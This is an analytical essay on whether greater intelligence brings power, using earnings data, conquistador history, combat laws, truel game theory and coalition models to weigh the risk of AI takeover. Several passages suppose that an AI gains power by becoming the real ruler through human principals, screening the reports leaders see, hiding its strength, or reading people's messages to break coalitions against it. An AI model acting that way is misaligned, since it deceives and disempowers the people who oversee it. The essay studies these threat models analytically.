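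Leaders' ratings can also differ from their results. Antonakis told the University of Lausanne that a very high IQ should matter less in strategic roles, where people judge a leader mainly by whether targets are met. Research on US presidents found that the brighter ones tended to perform better in office, but that the brightest had won by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical explanation was that people prefer to be governed badly by leaders they can understand.

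Simonton assumes that clever leaders do not simplify what they say, because this might sound condescending to some listeners and naive to others. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that if a leader could simplify a message and still have everyone accept it, the penalty would disappear and extra intelligence would always help, though by less and less. A superintelligence should be good at explaining things to people of any ability. The study is therefore a reason to expect very clever humans to have trouble winning followers, but only a weak reason to expect the same of a superintelligence.

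### The disputed plateau among top earners

Data on pay also challenge the idea of a steady relationship. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked cognitive scores from military enlistment to the wages of 59,000 Swedish men. Higher earners had clearly higher scores up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, the average score stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports a similar result for status: differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and MPs were unrelated to their cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) suggests that luck and family background probably matter more in determining who reaches the very top.

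The Swedish plateau has not turned up in neighbouring countries. This matters because if intelligence stopped mattering at an IQ of about 115, a superintelligence might gain little from having more. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) examines Finnish conscripts, using earnings at the same ages as the Swedish data, 35 to 45. The Finnish curve closely resembled the Swedish one up to about the 90th percentile of earnings, but above that it became steeper instead of flat. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings had test scores that averaged around the 68th percentile, while men in the top 1 percent averaged around the 80th. The Finnish data replace the very highest wages with a single lower figure, but that would tend to hide a steep rise, not create one. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different.

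He then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg. Their paper *Steeper at the Top*, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found that ability rose fastest among the highest earners in both countries. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores. The Swedish CEO data do not fit a plateau well either, since Adams and colleagues found that CEOs of larger companies had better traits and that pay rose with those traits in a nearly straight line.

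Top-earning men in all three countries are about one standard deviation above a typical man in intelligence, which is what one would expect if intelligence were one advantage among several. The shape of the curve relating intelligence to income varies more between the countries than the intelligence of top earners does.

For the AI question, how much clever people earn matters more than how clever high earners are. If rich families placed untalented sons in the best-paid jobs, for example, the average score among top earners would fall, but talented people might still gain from being even more talented. Terviö also looked at earnings by ability, and found that in Finland they rose at every level of ability and somewhat faster near the top. So within the human range there is little sign of the cap that Chollet suspects. However, earnings are an imperfect measure of power, because someone can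 be well paid, as a surgeon is, and have authority over very few people.

### From human differences to a much larger gap

Some readers of Patel's essay objected that he had concluded too much from the fact that powerful people are not the most intelligent. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and said that charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk also matter. The Swedish interview scores support the claim that other traits matter. Persistence and emotional stability do not count as intelligence under the definition used here, but an AI system could have either without being more intelligent, so they are not necessarily a human advantage.

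The strong claim also supposes a much larger gap in intelligence than the differences between people. If each standard deviation of intelligence added 0.3 standard deviations of power, without limit, a mind 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be 6 above average in power, a level that about one person in a billion exceeds. The human correlation therefore cannot refute the strong claim, because even a weak relationship can produce dominance if the lead in intelligence is large enough.

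The data can't do much to support the claim either. No human is near 20 standard deviations above average, and the Swedish scale gives the same top score to everyone above an IQ of about 126. More importantly, the men in these studies all had bodies, legal rights and a recognized place in society, so the data show that intelligence helps people who already have these things, but not how far it would take someone who had none of them.

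In Sweden, people with less standing or fewer connections seem to get less power for the same ability. In the elections that Dal Bó and colleagues studied, women were half of the population but only a quarter of mayors, and people born abroad were 14 percent of the population but less than 3 percent of mayors. A lack of talent is unlikely to explain the gap for women, since female politicians exceeded other women in earning ability by at least as much as male politicians exceeded other men. Interest in politics may differ between groups, however, and immigrants may face a language barrier. An AI system would start with less standing than any of these groups. This pattern is evidence for the input view, although a defender of the strong claim can reply that a superintelligence would be far better than any human at overcoming such barriers.

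### Why intelligence may pay nations more than individuals

Patel thinks we should look for the power of intelligence in whole populations, not individual careers. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The proposed reason is that intelligence has spillovers, meaning it also benefits other people. On this view, a more intelligent population saves more, cooperates more and coordinates well enough to build things like semiconductors and space shuttles, which no individual could build alone.

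Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. But 18th- and 19th-century Britain had many people like Trevithick, which helped it build a global empire. Trevithick is a single case, chosen because his life ended badly, whereas James Watt grew rich from steam engines. Still, the general point is plausible, because inventors rarely keep most of the value of what they invent. Terviö mentions research finding that about 7 percent of Finnish men with the top score in visual reasoning are inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those who score below the median. Society may gain a lot from this higher rate of invention without the inventors gaining much influence.

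The evidence about countries is weaker than the evidence about individuals. Many national IQ averages come from small samples that do not represent the country. In the best-known collection, Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen estimated averages for countries with no tests from their neighbours' scores. A test designed in one culture may also measure something other than intelligence in another, such as familiarity with written puzzles or with being tested.

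Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Wealth pays for schools, food and health care, all of which can raise test scores. Finnish conscripts born in 1962 scored an average of 5.05 on the army's nine-point scale. The average had risen to 5.87 just before the army adjusted the scale in the mid-1990s. That is a rise of about six IQ points in little more than a decade, far too fast to be genetic. If scores can change that much within one country, a gap between a rich country and a poor one could easily be partly due to wealth.

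Even with perfect data, IQ and income could correlate much more strongly across countries than across individuals without any spillovers. Luck and personal choices heavily affect an individual's income, but they largely cancel out in an average over millions of people. To show that spillovers exist, Jones needs evidence that an extra IQ point goes with a larger increase in income for countries than for individuals, and that the higher IQ causes the increase.

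If he is right, his argument fits badly with the idea of a lone superintelligence taking over, because spillovers go to others. Trevithick's engines benefited the people who used them far more than they benefited him, and an AI system whose owners sell its work would be in the same position. This fits with Patel, who expects automated firms, not a lone AI, to outcompete everyone else. One of his readers was not reassured, because AI systems can communicate with each other more easily than with people, so a population of them might keep among themselves the kind of benefits that Trevithick's inventions gave to Britain. To do that, they would have to own what they produced and trade mostly with each other, and high intelligence alone does not bring about either.

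## Conquests by small forces

An AI system with no standing in human society is more like a conqueror arriving from outside than like the men in the Swedish data, who rose within institutions that already recognized them. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that three expeditions of the early 1500s show how little a conqueror needs to start with. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each usually led at most about a thousand European soldiers, against states with far more people and wealth.

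Kokotajlo was replying to people, including Grace, whom he took to be claiming that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, an AI that started in a laboratory with little money would need either godlike technology or much faster growth than everyone else. The conquistadors had no godlike technology, knew little about the places they invaded and fought one another during the conquests. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with only a modest lead in technology and strategy. This supports a version of the conditional claim, since the conquistadors brought ships, weapons and money.

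### How Tenochtitlan fell

Joshua Rapp Learn writes in *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* that Cortés landed near Veracruz on 22 April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people. The governor of Cuba had ordered him only to explore and trade, so he scuttled his ships to stop the governor's supporters from sailing home. He depended on two interpreters. Malintzin, a Nahua woman whom the Maya had given him as a slave, translated between the Aztecs' language and Maya, and a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya translated between Maya and Spanish.

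Cortés then marched inland with 300 Spaniards, 50 local warriors and 200 porters. A 2007 HistoryNet article describes his arrival in Tlaxcala, an independent confederacy that had been at war with the Aztecs for nearly six decades. The Tlaxcalans ambushed him with about 3,000 men, attacked again on the following days and then tried a night assault. By the end of the fighting, 50 of the 300 Spaniards were dead and most of the others were wounded. The porters could have carried only enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting.

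Tlaxcala's council then stopped the attacks and made an alliance with him. The Aztecs had almost encircled Tlaxcala, and the council had seen that Spanish guns and crossbows could open gaps in a line of warriors. The Spaniards were too few to exploit those gaps, but the Tlaxcalan army was large enough to do so.

The alliance added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to Cortés's force. On 8 November 1519 he entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, an island city of more than 200,000 people. By his own account, he arrested the emperor Moctezuma a week later and ruled through him for over five months. The historian Camilla Townsend finds this implausible in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). She thinks Cortés was probably a guest until about April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest him. Cortés marched to the coast, defeated Narváez and recruited his men. While he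 was away, the Spaniards in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them.

On 30 June 1520 the Spaniards fled along the narrow causeways, and Cortés lost two thirds of his men, according to Nancy Fitch's *The Conquest of Mexico* (2004). Townsend puts the dead at 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala. Smallpox, which had arrived with Narváez's force, was spreading through the region and killed Moctezuma's successor. Seven ships brought Cortés more men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more came early the next year. On 28 April 1521 he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers.

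Texcoco, an Aztec city on the lake around the capital, also joined him. This gave him a place to launch small warships fitted out with parts from the fleet he had scuttled. The siege of the capital began on 26 May 1521 and ended with its surrender on 13 August. Kokotajlo puts the attackers at about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors.

### Pizarro and Afonso

Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Smallpox had already killed an emperor and his heir, and the new emperor, Atahualpa, had just beaten his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised peace, ambushed Atahualpa's retinue at their meeting and took him hostage. For months Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner, then murdered him and marched on the capital with the help of some Inca generals. Manco Inca, whom Pizarro installed as a puppet emperor, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish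 reinforcements but could not retake the capital. Spanish control was not complete until 1572.

Afonso is the best case for Kokotajlo's view that the technological lead could be small. The states around the Indian Ocean had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. He usually had about a thousand men, along with local allies and some support from home. Kokotajlo says Afonso carried out a plan to seize the region's strategic ports between 1506 and 1513. This is a little generous, because he failed to take Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz only in 1515. One of Kokotajlo's readers quotes a military historian who says that no other ships in the region could beat Portuguese warships. A naval advantage also matters most at a port, so his success is weaker evidence of how a small force could subdue a whole society.

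### What numbers demand of quality

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two simple models of combat that help show what 500 men would have to do to beat 50,000. One, the linear law, describes hand-to-hand fighting, in which each person faces one opponent at a time and the rest wait their turn. An army's strength is then its size multiplied by the quality of its fighters.

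With aimed fire, everyone can shoot at once. The larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so its numbers help it twice. Let A and B be the sizes of the two armies, and let α and β be the rates at which one fighter on each side puts opponents out of action. Then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

The quantity αA² − βB² stays constant during the battle, so army A wins if αA² is larger than βB². Under this square law, an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The table gives the average advantage per fighter that the attackers need to break even.

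| Attackers | Defenders | Hand-to-hand fighting | Aimed fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50,000 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 25,000 | 25,500 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |

In the second row, the 500 have found 24,500 allies elsewhere. If these allies fight only as well as the enemy, each of the original 500 must still be worth 51 opponents in hand-to-hand fighting. In the third row, the allies have defected from the defenders, and each of the 500 needs to be worth only two opponents. Mexico was closer to the third row, because most of the warriors who besieged Tenochtitlan had been Aztec subjects.

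The conquistadors claimed to kill 20 or 25 enemies for every man they lost, which HistoryNet considers an exaggeration. Even at 25 to 1, 500 men could beat only 12,500 enemies under the linear law. So without allies, the Spaniards' superiority in battle would not have been enough to defeat the whole empire at once.

The laws leave out supply, terrain, fatigue and morale, and real armies usually run away long before the last fighter falls. Attempts to fit the laws to records of real battles have had mixed results. The laws also assume one big battle. If the 50,000 came in ten separate groups of 5,000, the advantage needed under the square law would drop from 10,000 to 1,000. The laws also count each fighter's contribution separately, but the Spaniards in Mexico were most useful as shock troops who made the thousands behind them more effective.

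### Whose conquest was it?

Historians object most strongly to the idea that a few hundred Spaniards did the conquering. Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that Spaniards made up less than 1 percent of the besiegers. Cortés did not fully control the rest. In late June 1521 the defenders killed over a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, about a tenth of the company at the time, and tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home. They came back in July, when the defenders were retreating.

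Restall argues that when the city fell, Texcoco and Tlaxcala were better placed to control the region than the thousand Spaniards there, and the wars in and around the old empire went on for another 26 years. He traces the story of an astonishing victory to the conquistadors, who wrote their accounts to promote themselves. In an earlier book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), quoted in a HistoryNet review, he calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was very lucky and managed to survive a civil war among indigenous peoples.

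The archaeologist David Carballo makes a similar case in *Native conquistadors*. Tlaxcala wanted to change the regional order in its own favour, so it supplied food, a refuge, knowledge of the land and tens of thousands of seasoned warriors. Carballo also told Learn that native people were coaching Cortés "all the time". The Totonacs of the coast, for example, told him that Tlaxcala was an enemy of the Aztecs and might help him.

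Kokotajlo accepts that nearly all of the army was indigenous, and puts the indigenous share at 98 percent. He thinks this supports his argument, because recruiting allies is a skill. In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer persuades people to obey by seeming a better choice than rival rulers, and by beating those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. He imagines humans with AI advisers defeating humans without them, and the advisers then gradually becoming the real rulers.

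One reader of the talk compared this process to getting rich. The wealthiest people are not a million times more intelligent or hard-working than average, but they are good enough to keep control of a business that can grow as large as the world economy. Similarly, once a conqueror has enough of an advantage to win the first few allies, the size of the final conquest may depend mostly on how much there is to conquer.

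This explains well how power can grow from a small base, but it is less clear that the Spaniards' skill drove the process. Cortés was close to defeat when Tlaxcala stopped its attacks, and he could not have forced it to do so. He relied a good deal on terror as well as diplomacy. Townsend notes that by Cortés's own account, he burned more than ten villages during the war with Tlaxcala, and later destroyed towns that received messengers from Tenochtitlan.

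The allies' fate afterwards is more worrying for the AI case. Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the cities they defeated and left them to run their own affairs, and Carballo thinks the allies expected something similar from Spain. Tlaxcala got much of what it wanted, including the defeat of the Aztecs and partial autonomy for the rest of the century. But the region as a whole came under a foreign power that wanted direct control. People who accepted an AI's help against a rival could make a similar mistake by misjudging what it would do once it no longer needed them, even if it never outwitted them in the negotiations.

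### Technology without a gap in intelligence

Townsend gives technology much more credit than Restall does. In her view, the Spaniards came close to disaster several times, but if Cortés had failed, another expedition would soon have succeeded. On open ground, armoured men with horses were nearly invincible. After Cortés was driven out of Tenochtitlan and began fighting again, several weeks and many battles passed before one of his men died of wounds.

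She also thinks technology kept the alliance together. Nearby towns could not protect their people from cavalry raids, and they could see that ships kept coming. After the defeat in June 1521, Cortés reported that another ship had arrived with powder and crossbows just before he reported that the surrounding peoples had come over to his side. This is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's statement that the conquests were more or less complete without support from home.

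The size of the technological lead depends partly on how one measures it. The military historian quoted by Kokotajlo's reader describes Native American armies as thousands of years behind those of Eurasia, and thinks that horses, steel or disease alone would probably have been enough for an invader. HistoryNet's account is more cautious, noting that obsidian blades were sharper than steel and that many Spaniards replaced their own armour with the local quilted cotton.

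Kokotajlo agrees that the Spaniards won because of their technology, but argues that their lead did not look decisive in advance. From a list of their equipment, he would have guessed that they could beat a force perhaps ten times their size, yet they defeated empires ten thousand times larger. This is a useful warning against judging an AI's prospects from a list of its assets, but the Spaniards' allies account for much of the gap between his guess and the outcome.

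Townsend argues that this gap in technology did not imply a gap in intelligence. She follows the biologist Jared Diamond, who argued that people in Eurasia had better wild plants to domesticate, so they took up full-time farming earlier and had longer to develop technology as settled societies. The Aztecs responded intelligently to weapons they had never seen. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, learned to zigzag their canoes so that gunners could not aim at them, and opened a dike to trap the attackers. When they captured a cannon, they realized they had neither the ammunition nor the training to use it, so they sank it in the lake. Although they were as intelligent as the Spanish, they could not invent steel and gunpowder during a two-year war.

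### Disease

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argued that disease was the main reason the American empires fell. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox and the peoples of the Americas had none. He added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African states had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had immunity to Old World diseases, while malaria kept killing Europeans until they had quinine.

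Kokotajlo replied that Afonso succeeded without help from disease. In Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had already won over Tlaxcala, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Even if disease had destroyed 90 percent of an empire's strength, an invader facing odds of 10,000 to 1 would still have faced odds of 1,000 to 1. Barnett answered that a society that loses nine tenths of its people loses more than nine tenths of its strength, because its chain of command collapses and many of the survivors are ill, disabled or looking for someone to blame. Barnett is right that deaths alone understate the damage, though Kokotajlo thought the first epidemics killed closer to half the population than to 90 percent.

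Kokotajlo initially cautioned that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories. Before reading the first, he wrote down predictions, which he later scored in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. There he judged that Cortés would have had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50 percent, mainly because Cortés had ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived. If Townsend is right that Cortés mostly invented those months of rule, the estimate should be lower.

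### Expeditions that failed

Three famous victories may give a misleading impression of how often small forces win. Kokotajlo replies that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell to expeditions from the same small part of the world within about 15 years. He also says that, before he found Afonso, he had predicted a third case would exist. When someone asked him about failed conquistadors after his talk, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

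Some of the failed expeditions had much the same advantages as Cortés. Juan Ponce de León tried to found a colony in Florida in 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, but local people attacked and he died of his wound. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten on the coast of Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru and used the same tactic of taking local leaders hostage. From 1539 he led more than 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States. They won battles, which Townsend counts among the victories of European technology, but de Soto died on the way, and the expedition lost about half its men and left no colony.

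The Maya of Yucatán also held out. Francisco de Montejo, another veteran of Cortés's expedition, invaded in 1527 but had been forced to withdraw by 1535. Some Maya states stayed independent until the end of the 17th century, and the Chichimecs of northern Mexico fought the Spaniards for decades. One reader of Kokotajlo's predictions suggested that the Maya were more resilient because they were already fragmented. The Aztec and Inca empires each had a ruler to capture, subjects who wanted to rebel and a tax system that conquerors could take over. The same advantages achieved much less against societies without these weaknesses.

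### Cunning, experience and intelligence

Kokotajlo doubts that technology can be the whole explanation. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better. He suggests that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning. He attributes this cunning to experience, because it would be too great a coincidence for one small region to produce so many born geniuses. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast.

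The evidence that the conquistadors had more experience is better than the evidence that they were more cunning. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before setting out, whereas the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. The Aztecs learned about cannons and cavalry by losing battles, and never fully mastered the use of pikes against horses. Kokotajlo predicted that the Aztecs had been worse at diplomacy, but when he checked, he marked the answer "unclear" because he could not tell how unreasonable their mistakes were.

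To apply this to AI, Kokotajlo has to assume that greater intelligence could substitute for greater experience. It might partly do so, since a better reasoner needs fewer examples to learn from. But Atahualpa did not know that men like Pizarro had captured another emperor a decade earlier, and he probably could not have worked that out by reasoning alone. An AI trained on the written record would know a great deal about human politics, including Pizarro's conquest. That would be an advantage in knowledge rather than intelligence, and people advised by other AI systems could have much of the same knowledge.

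The two sides in these conquests were probably about equally intelligent and differed in almost everything else, so the conquests do not isolate the effect of intelligence. That would require two sides with the same weapons, immunity, information and allies, one of them much more intelligent than the other. The conquests do refute the idea that a challenger must start out stronger than everyone else combined, because better technology can attract allies, who can supply the numbers. They do not show that intelligence could replace the technology, since even Pizarro's 168 men arrived with horses and steel.

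## The theory of coalitions

Cortés succeeded because the Tlaxcalans and others sided with him, but people can also unite against a powerful newcomer. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain when they do. One of its best-known examples is a three-person duel in which the worst shot is the most likely to survive.

### The three-way duel

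In a puzzle from *Triple Duel* (Lee, 1999), three men fight a duel. Smith always hits his target, Brown hits 80 percent of the time and Jones 50 percent, and all three know this. They draw lots for the firing order, then take turns firing one shot each until only one is alive. On his turn, a man may aim at any opponent or miss on purpose. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* (Ilinskiy, Izmalkov and Savvateev, 2024) traces the general idea to a 1937 puzzle book.

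The way to solve it is to start with the duels that remain once somebody is dead. A man facing Smith gets at most one shot, so if he fires first he survives with probability 4/5 (Brown) or 1/2 (Jones). If Smith fires first, Smith wins. When Jones fires first against Brown, he either hits at once or misses and needs Brown to miss too, which puts them back where they started. His chance q therefore satisfies

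q = 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/5)q,

which gives q = 5/9. If Brown fires first, the same reasoning gives Brown 8/9 and Jones 1/9.

In a two-person duel, the better shot is always more likely to win if a coin toss decides who fires first. Smith then beats Brown 60 percent of the time and Jones 75 percent of the time, and Brown beats Jones 67 percent of the time.

While all three are alive, Smith should aim at Brown, because he would rather have Jones shoot at him next than Brown. Brown should aim at Smith, because if Brown killed Jones, Smith would then kill Brown. Jones should miss on purpose until one of the other two is dead. If he kills Smith, Brown fires next and Jones has only a 1/9 chance of surviving. If he kills Brown, Smith kills him. If he misses, Smith and Brown fight each other, and Jones gets the first shot at the survivor, with a 1/2 chance of surviving against Smith or 5/9 against Brown.

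All that matters now is whether Smith or Brown fires first, and the lots make these equally likely.

- If Smith fires first, he kills Brown. Jones then has one shot at Smith, so Smith and Jones each survive with probability 1/2.
- If Brown fires first, he kills Smith with probability 4/5 and then faces Jones, who fires first. Otherwise Smith kills Brown, and Jones has one shot at Smith. Brown's chance is 4/5 × 4/9 = 16/45, Smith's is 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10, and Jones has the remaining 49/90.

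The averages are 30 percent for Smith, 17.8 percent for Brown and 52.2 percent for Jones. The puzzle website page *Solution to: The Truel* reaches the same figures by working through all six firing orders.

### What the result depends on

Who does best depends on the rules. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, study a version in which the shooter is chosen at random before every shot. Jones gains nothing by missing on purpose, because he might not get the next turn, so he joins Brown in firing at Smith. The table compares survival chances, in percent, under the two sets of rules.

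| Rules and behaviour | Smith | Brown | Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, everyone plays their best | 30.0 | 17.8 | 52.2 |
| Fixed order, Smith and Brown keep a deal to kill Jones first | 43.0 | 55.0 | 2.0 |
| Random shooter, everyone plays their best | 29.0 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| Random shooter, everyone picks targets at random | 43.5 | 34.8 | 21.7 |
| Random shooter, Brown and Jones aim at each other | 62.8 | 15.5 | 21.7 |

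When everyone picks targets at random, each man's chance is proportional to his accuracy. Smith's chance falls from 43.5 to 29 percent once the others start choosing their targets sensibly. Each separately sees Smith as the bigger threat, so they don't have to agree to target him or even like each other.

The result also depends on the lack of binding deals. Smith and Brown would both gain a lot by agreeing to kill Jones before fighting each other. But if Brown fires first and kills Jones as agreed, Smith's next shot kills Brown, so Brown would want to break the deal. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, analysed related three-way duels between perfect shots. Without enforcement, at least one player always shot another. When all three chose at the same moment whether to fire and could enforce an agreement, one stable outcome was that they all held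 their fire and survived.

For the AI question, the most important assumption is probably the size of the gap in ability. Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, notes that the weakest does best only if the gaps are not extreme. If a, b and c are the accuracies of Smith, Brown and Jones, Smith's chance in the random-shooter version is

a² / [(a + b + c)(a + c)].

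If Brown hit only 8 percent of the time and Jones 5 percent, Smith would survive 84 percent of the time, even with both of them aiming at him.

More opponents can make up for this. Suppose Smith faces ten people who all aim at him and each hit 5 percent of the time. With k of them left, he hits one before they hit him with probability 1/(1 + 0.05k). Multiplying these probabilities for k from 1 to 10 gives him a 9 percent chance of winning, compared with 67 percent if everyone picked targets at random. Firing ten times as often as each opponent would raise his chance to 76 percent. A large lead in ability may therefore not be enough against a united group unless the agent is also fast, as AI systems are at many tasks.

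The duel also leaves out defence. Smith is as easy to hit as anyone else, but a superintelligence might be hard to find or switch off. Archetti shows that the advantage of being weak can disappear when better attackers are also better defenders, when fights can end without a winner, or when some fights involve only two people.

### Ruling groups that leave out the strongest

In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a similar problem in dictatorships, where no court can enforce a deal between members of the ruling group. Suppose three members have 3, 4 and 5 units of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest. Any two could expel the third. But the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses to take part, and all three stay.

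If a fourth member with 10 units joins, the original three expel him, even though he is the strongest. Together they hold 12 of the 22 units, a majority, and they know that none of them will be expelled afterwards. He cannot win over one or two of them, because he would then expel anyone who helped him.

His position is worst when he is much stronger than any other member but weaker than all of them combined. With 13 units he would outweigh the other three together and could rule alone. With only 4.5 units he would also be safe, because he and the members with 3 and 4 would expel the one with 5, which leaves each of them a larger share of the total power.

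An AI that gained power gradually and in full view might have to pass through that stage. This gives its opponents a reason to act early, and the AI a reason to hide its strength or grow very quickly. The model doesn't show how often real groups expel their strongest member, because it assumes that everyone knows everyone else's power and looks ahead perfectly.

### Foragers and chimpanzees

Human societies offer some evidence of this pattern. Many foraging bands have no strong rulers. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks this is because subordinates are firmly in control, not because early humans were naturally equal, as some scholars thought. In his view, people are as keen on status as other apes are. He calls the arrangement a "reverse dominance hierarchy", in which, according to a review in American Scientist, the rank and file act as a group to keep would-be dominators in check.

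Boehm argues that groups of bullied men killed persistently aggressive leaders, and that this made it risky for anyone to behave selfishly. Wrangham (2021), in *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, finds the idea plausible because executions occur in every kind of society on record. But he adds that nobody knows how common executions were in prehistory, or has properly modelled when subordinates gain from killing a leader who may be useful to them. The evidence that bands restrain bullies is therefore stronger than the evidence about how this affected human evolution.

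Chimpanzees also gang up on powerful males. The primatologist Frans de Waal writes in *Frans de Waal on the human primate* that the male with the most supporters usually wins, so size and strength are poor guides to rank. De Waal (1986) describes a case at Arnhem Zoo, where the second-ranking male, Luit, began to challenge the alpha male, Yeroen, in 1976. All the adult females helped Yeroen, but a younger male, Nikkie, supported Luit against them, and Luit became alpha. Yeroen later backed Nikkie, who replaced Luit and owed his position to Yeroen. By supporting the weaker challenger, Yeroen got more influence than he could have had under a leader strong enough not to need him.

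Events in the wild have sometimes been more violent. The Jane Goodall Institute (2016) reported that the males at Gombe in Tanzania attacked their once fearsome alpha, Ferdinand, when he returned from one of his absences. The group that had broken away from him included his sister's two sons. In *Intragroup Lethal Aggression in West African Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes verus)*, Pruetz, Ontl and colleagues infer that males at Fongoli in Senegal killed a former alpha.

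Long-term records give a better idea than single incidents of how much alliances usually matter. *Social bonds provide multiple pathways to reproductive success in wild male chimpanzees* (Feldblum, Krupenye and colleagues, 2021) covers 56 births at Gombe between 1980 and 2014 for which the father was known. Males with one standard deviation more close companions had 63 percent higher odds of being the father, after adjustment for age, rank and relatedness to the mother. Males who spent more time together in small parties were also more likely to fight on the same side. Friendship may not have caused all of the difference in odds, because healthier males may both attract more companions and father more young.

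Wrangham thinks human coalitions are far more dangerous to a leader than chimpanzee coalitions, because people can use language to plan an attack in advance. The victim then has no time to gather supporters, and the attackers run little risk. If he is right, the mental abilities of the weak greatly reduced the power of the strong. Such planning would help people against an AI only if they could keep it secret, which would be hard if the AI could read their messages.

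### Authority and the people a ruler needs

A human ruler's power depends mostly on other people's obedience. Authority is a recognized right to give orders, and it is legitimate when people think the holder ought to have it. A general's soldiers could easily overpower him, but each soldier obeys partly because he expects the others to. Such expectations can last even when the ruler has no ability. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was less than nine months old, and a council governed in his name.

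This supports Patel's view that power comes largely from authority and trust, and it makes a sudden takeover by a clever outsider harder. However, the same case suggests that it is possible to rule through someone else's authority, as the men who governed for Henry did, and as Pizarro did when he gave orders through Atahualpa. An AI that advised a president, drafted the orders and decided which reports the president saw could have great influence without anyone accepting it as a ruler. It would still depend on the president's trust, or on nobody noticing what it was doing.

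Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, explains why even dictators must look after some of their supporters. The selectorate is everyone with a potential say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader cannot do without. A leader can keep a small coalition loyal with money and privileges, but when the coalition is large, policies that benefit everyone are a cheaper way to keep its support.

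Backers also risk losing their place if they help a challenger take over. If a ruler needs 100 backers from a pool of 10,000, a backer who helps a challenger win has only about a 1 percent chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. This risk makes backers loyal, but only as long as the ruler keeps rewarding them.

On this theory, a lone AI would be weak because it would need soldiers, officials and engineers who could refuse to work for it. That could change if machines did most of those jobs. The winning coalition could then be very small, and a ruler, human or artificial, would have less reason to care what anyone else wanted.

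### Can a cleverer agent win more allies?

These models don't rule out the most capable agent leading the coalition instead of being its target. Amengual and Toral also study a version of the three-way duel in which the players try to convert each other to an opinion instead of killing each other, so each convert becomes a supporter. With success rates of 100, 80 and 50 percent, the most persuasive opinion becomes the favourite, but only narrowly, with a 38.6 percent chance of winning everyone over. When the researchers placed many players on a grid, the most persuasive opinion was always the favourite, even when very few players held it at the start.

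In that model, a convert immediately becomes as persuasive as the person who converted them. A human supporter of an AI could repeat its arguments but would not acquire its abilities, so the model overestimates how fast the AI's influence would spread. Only experiments can show how persuasive AI is.

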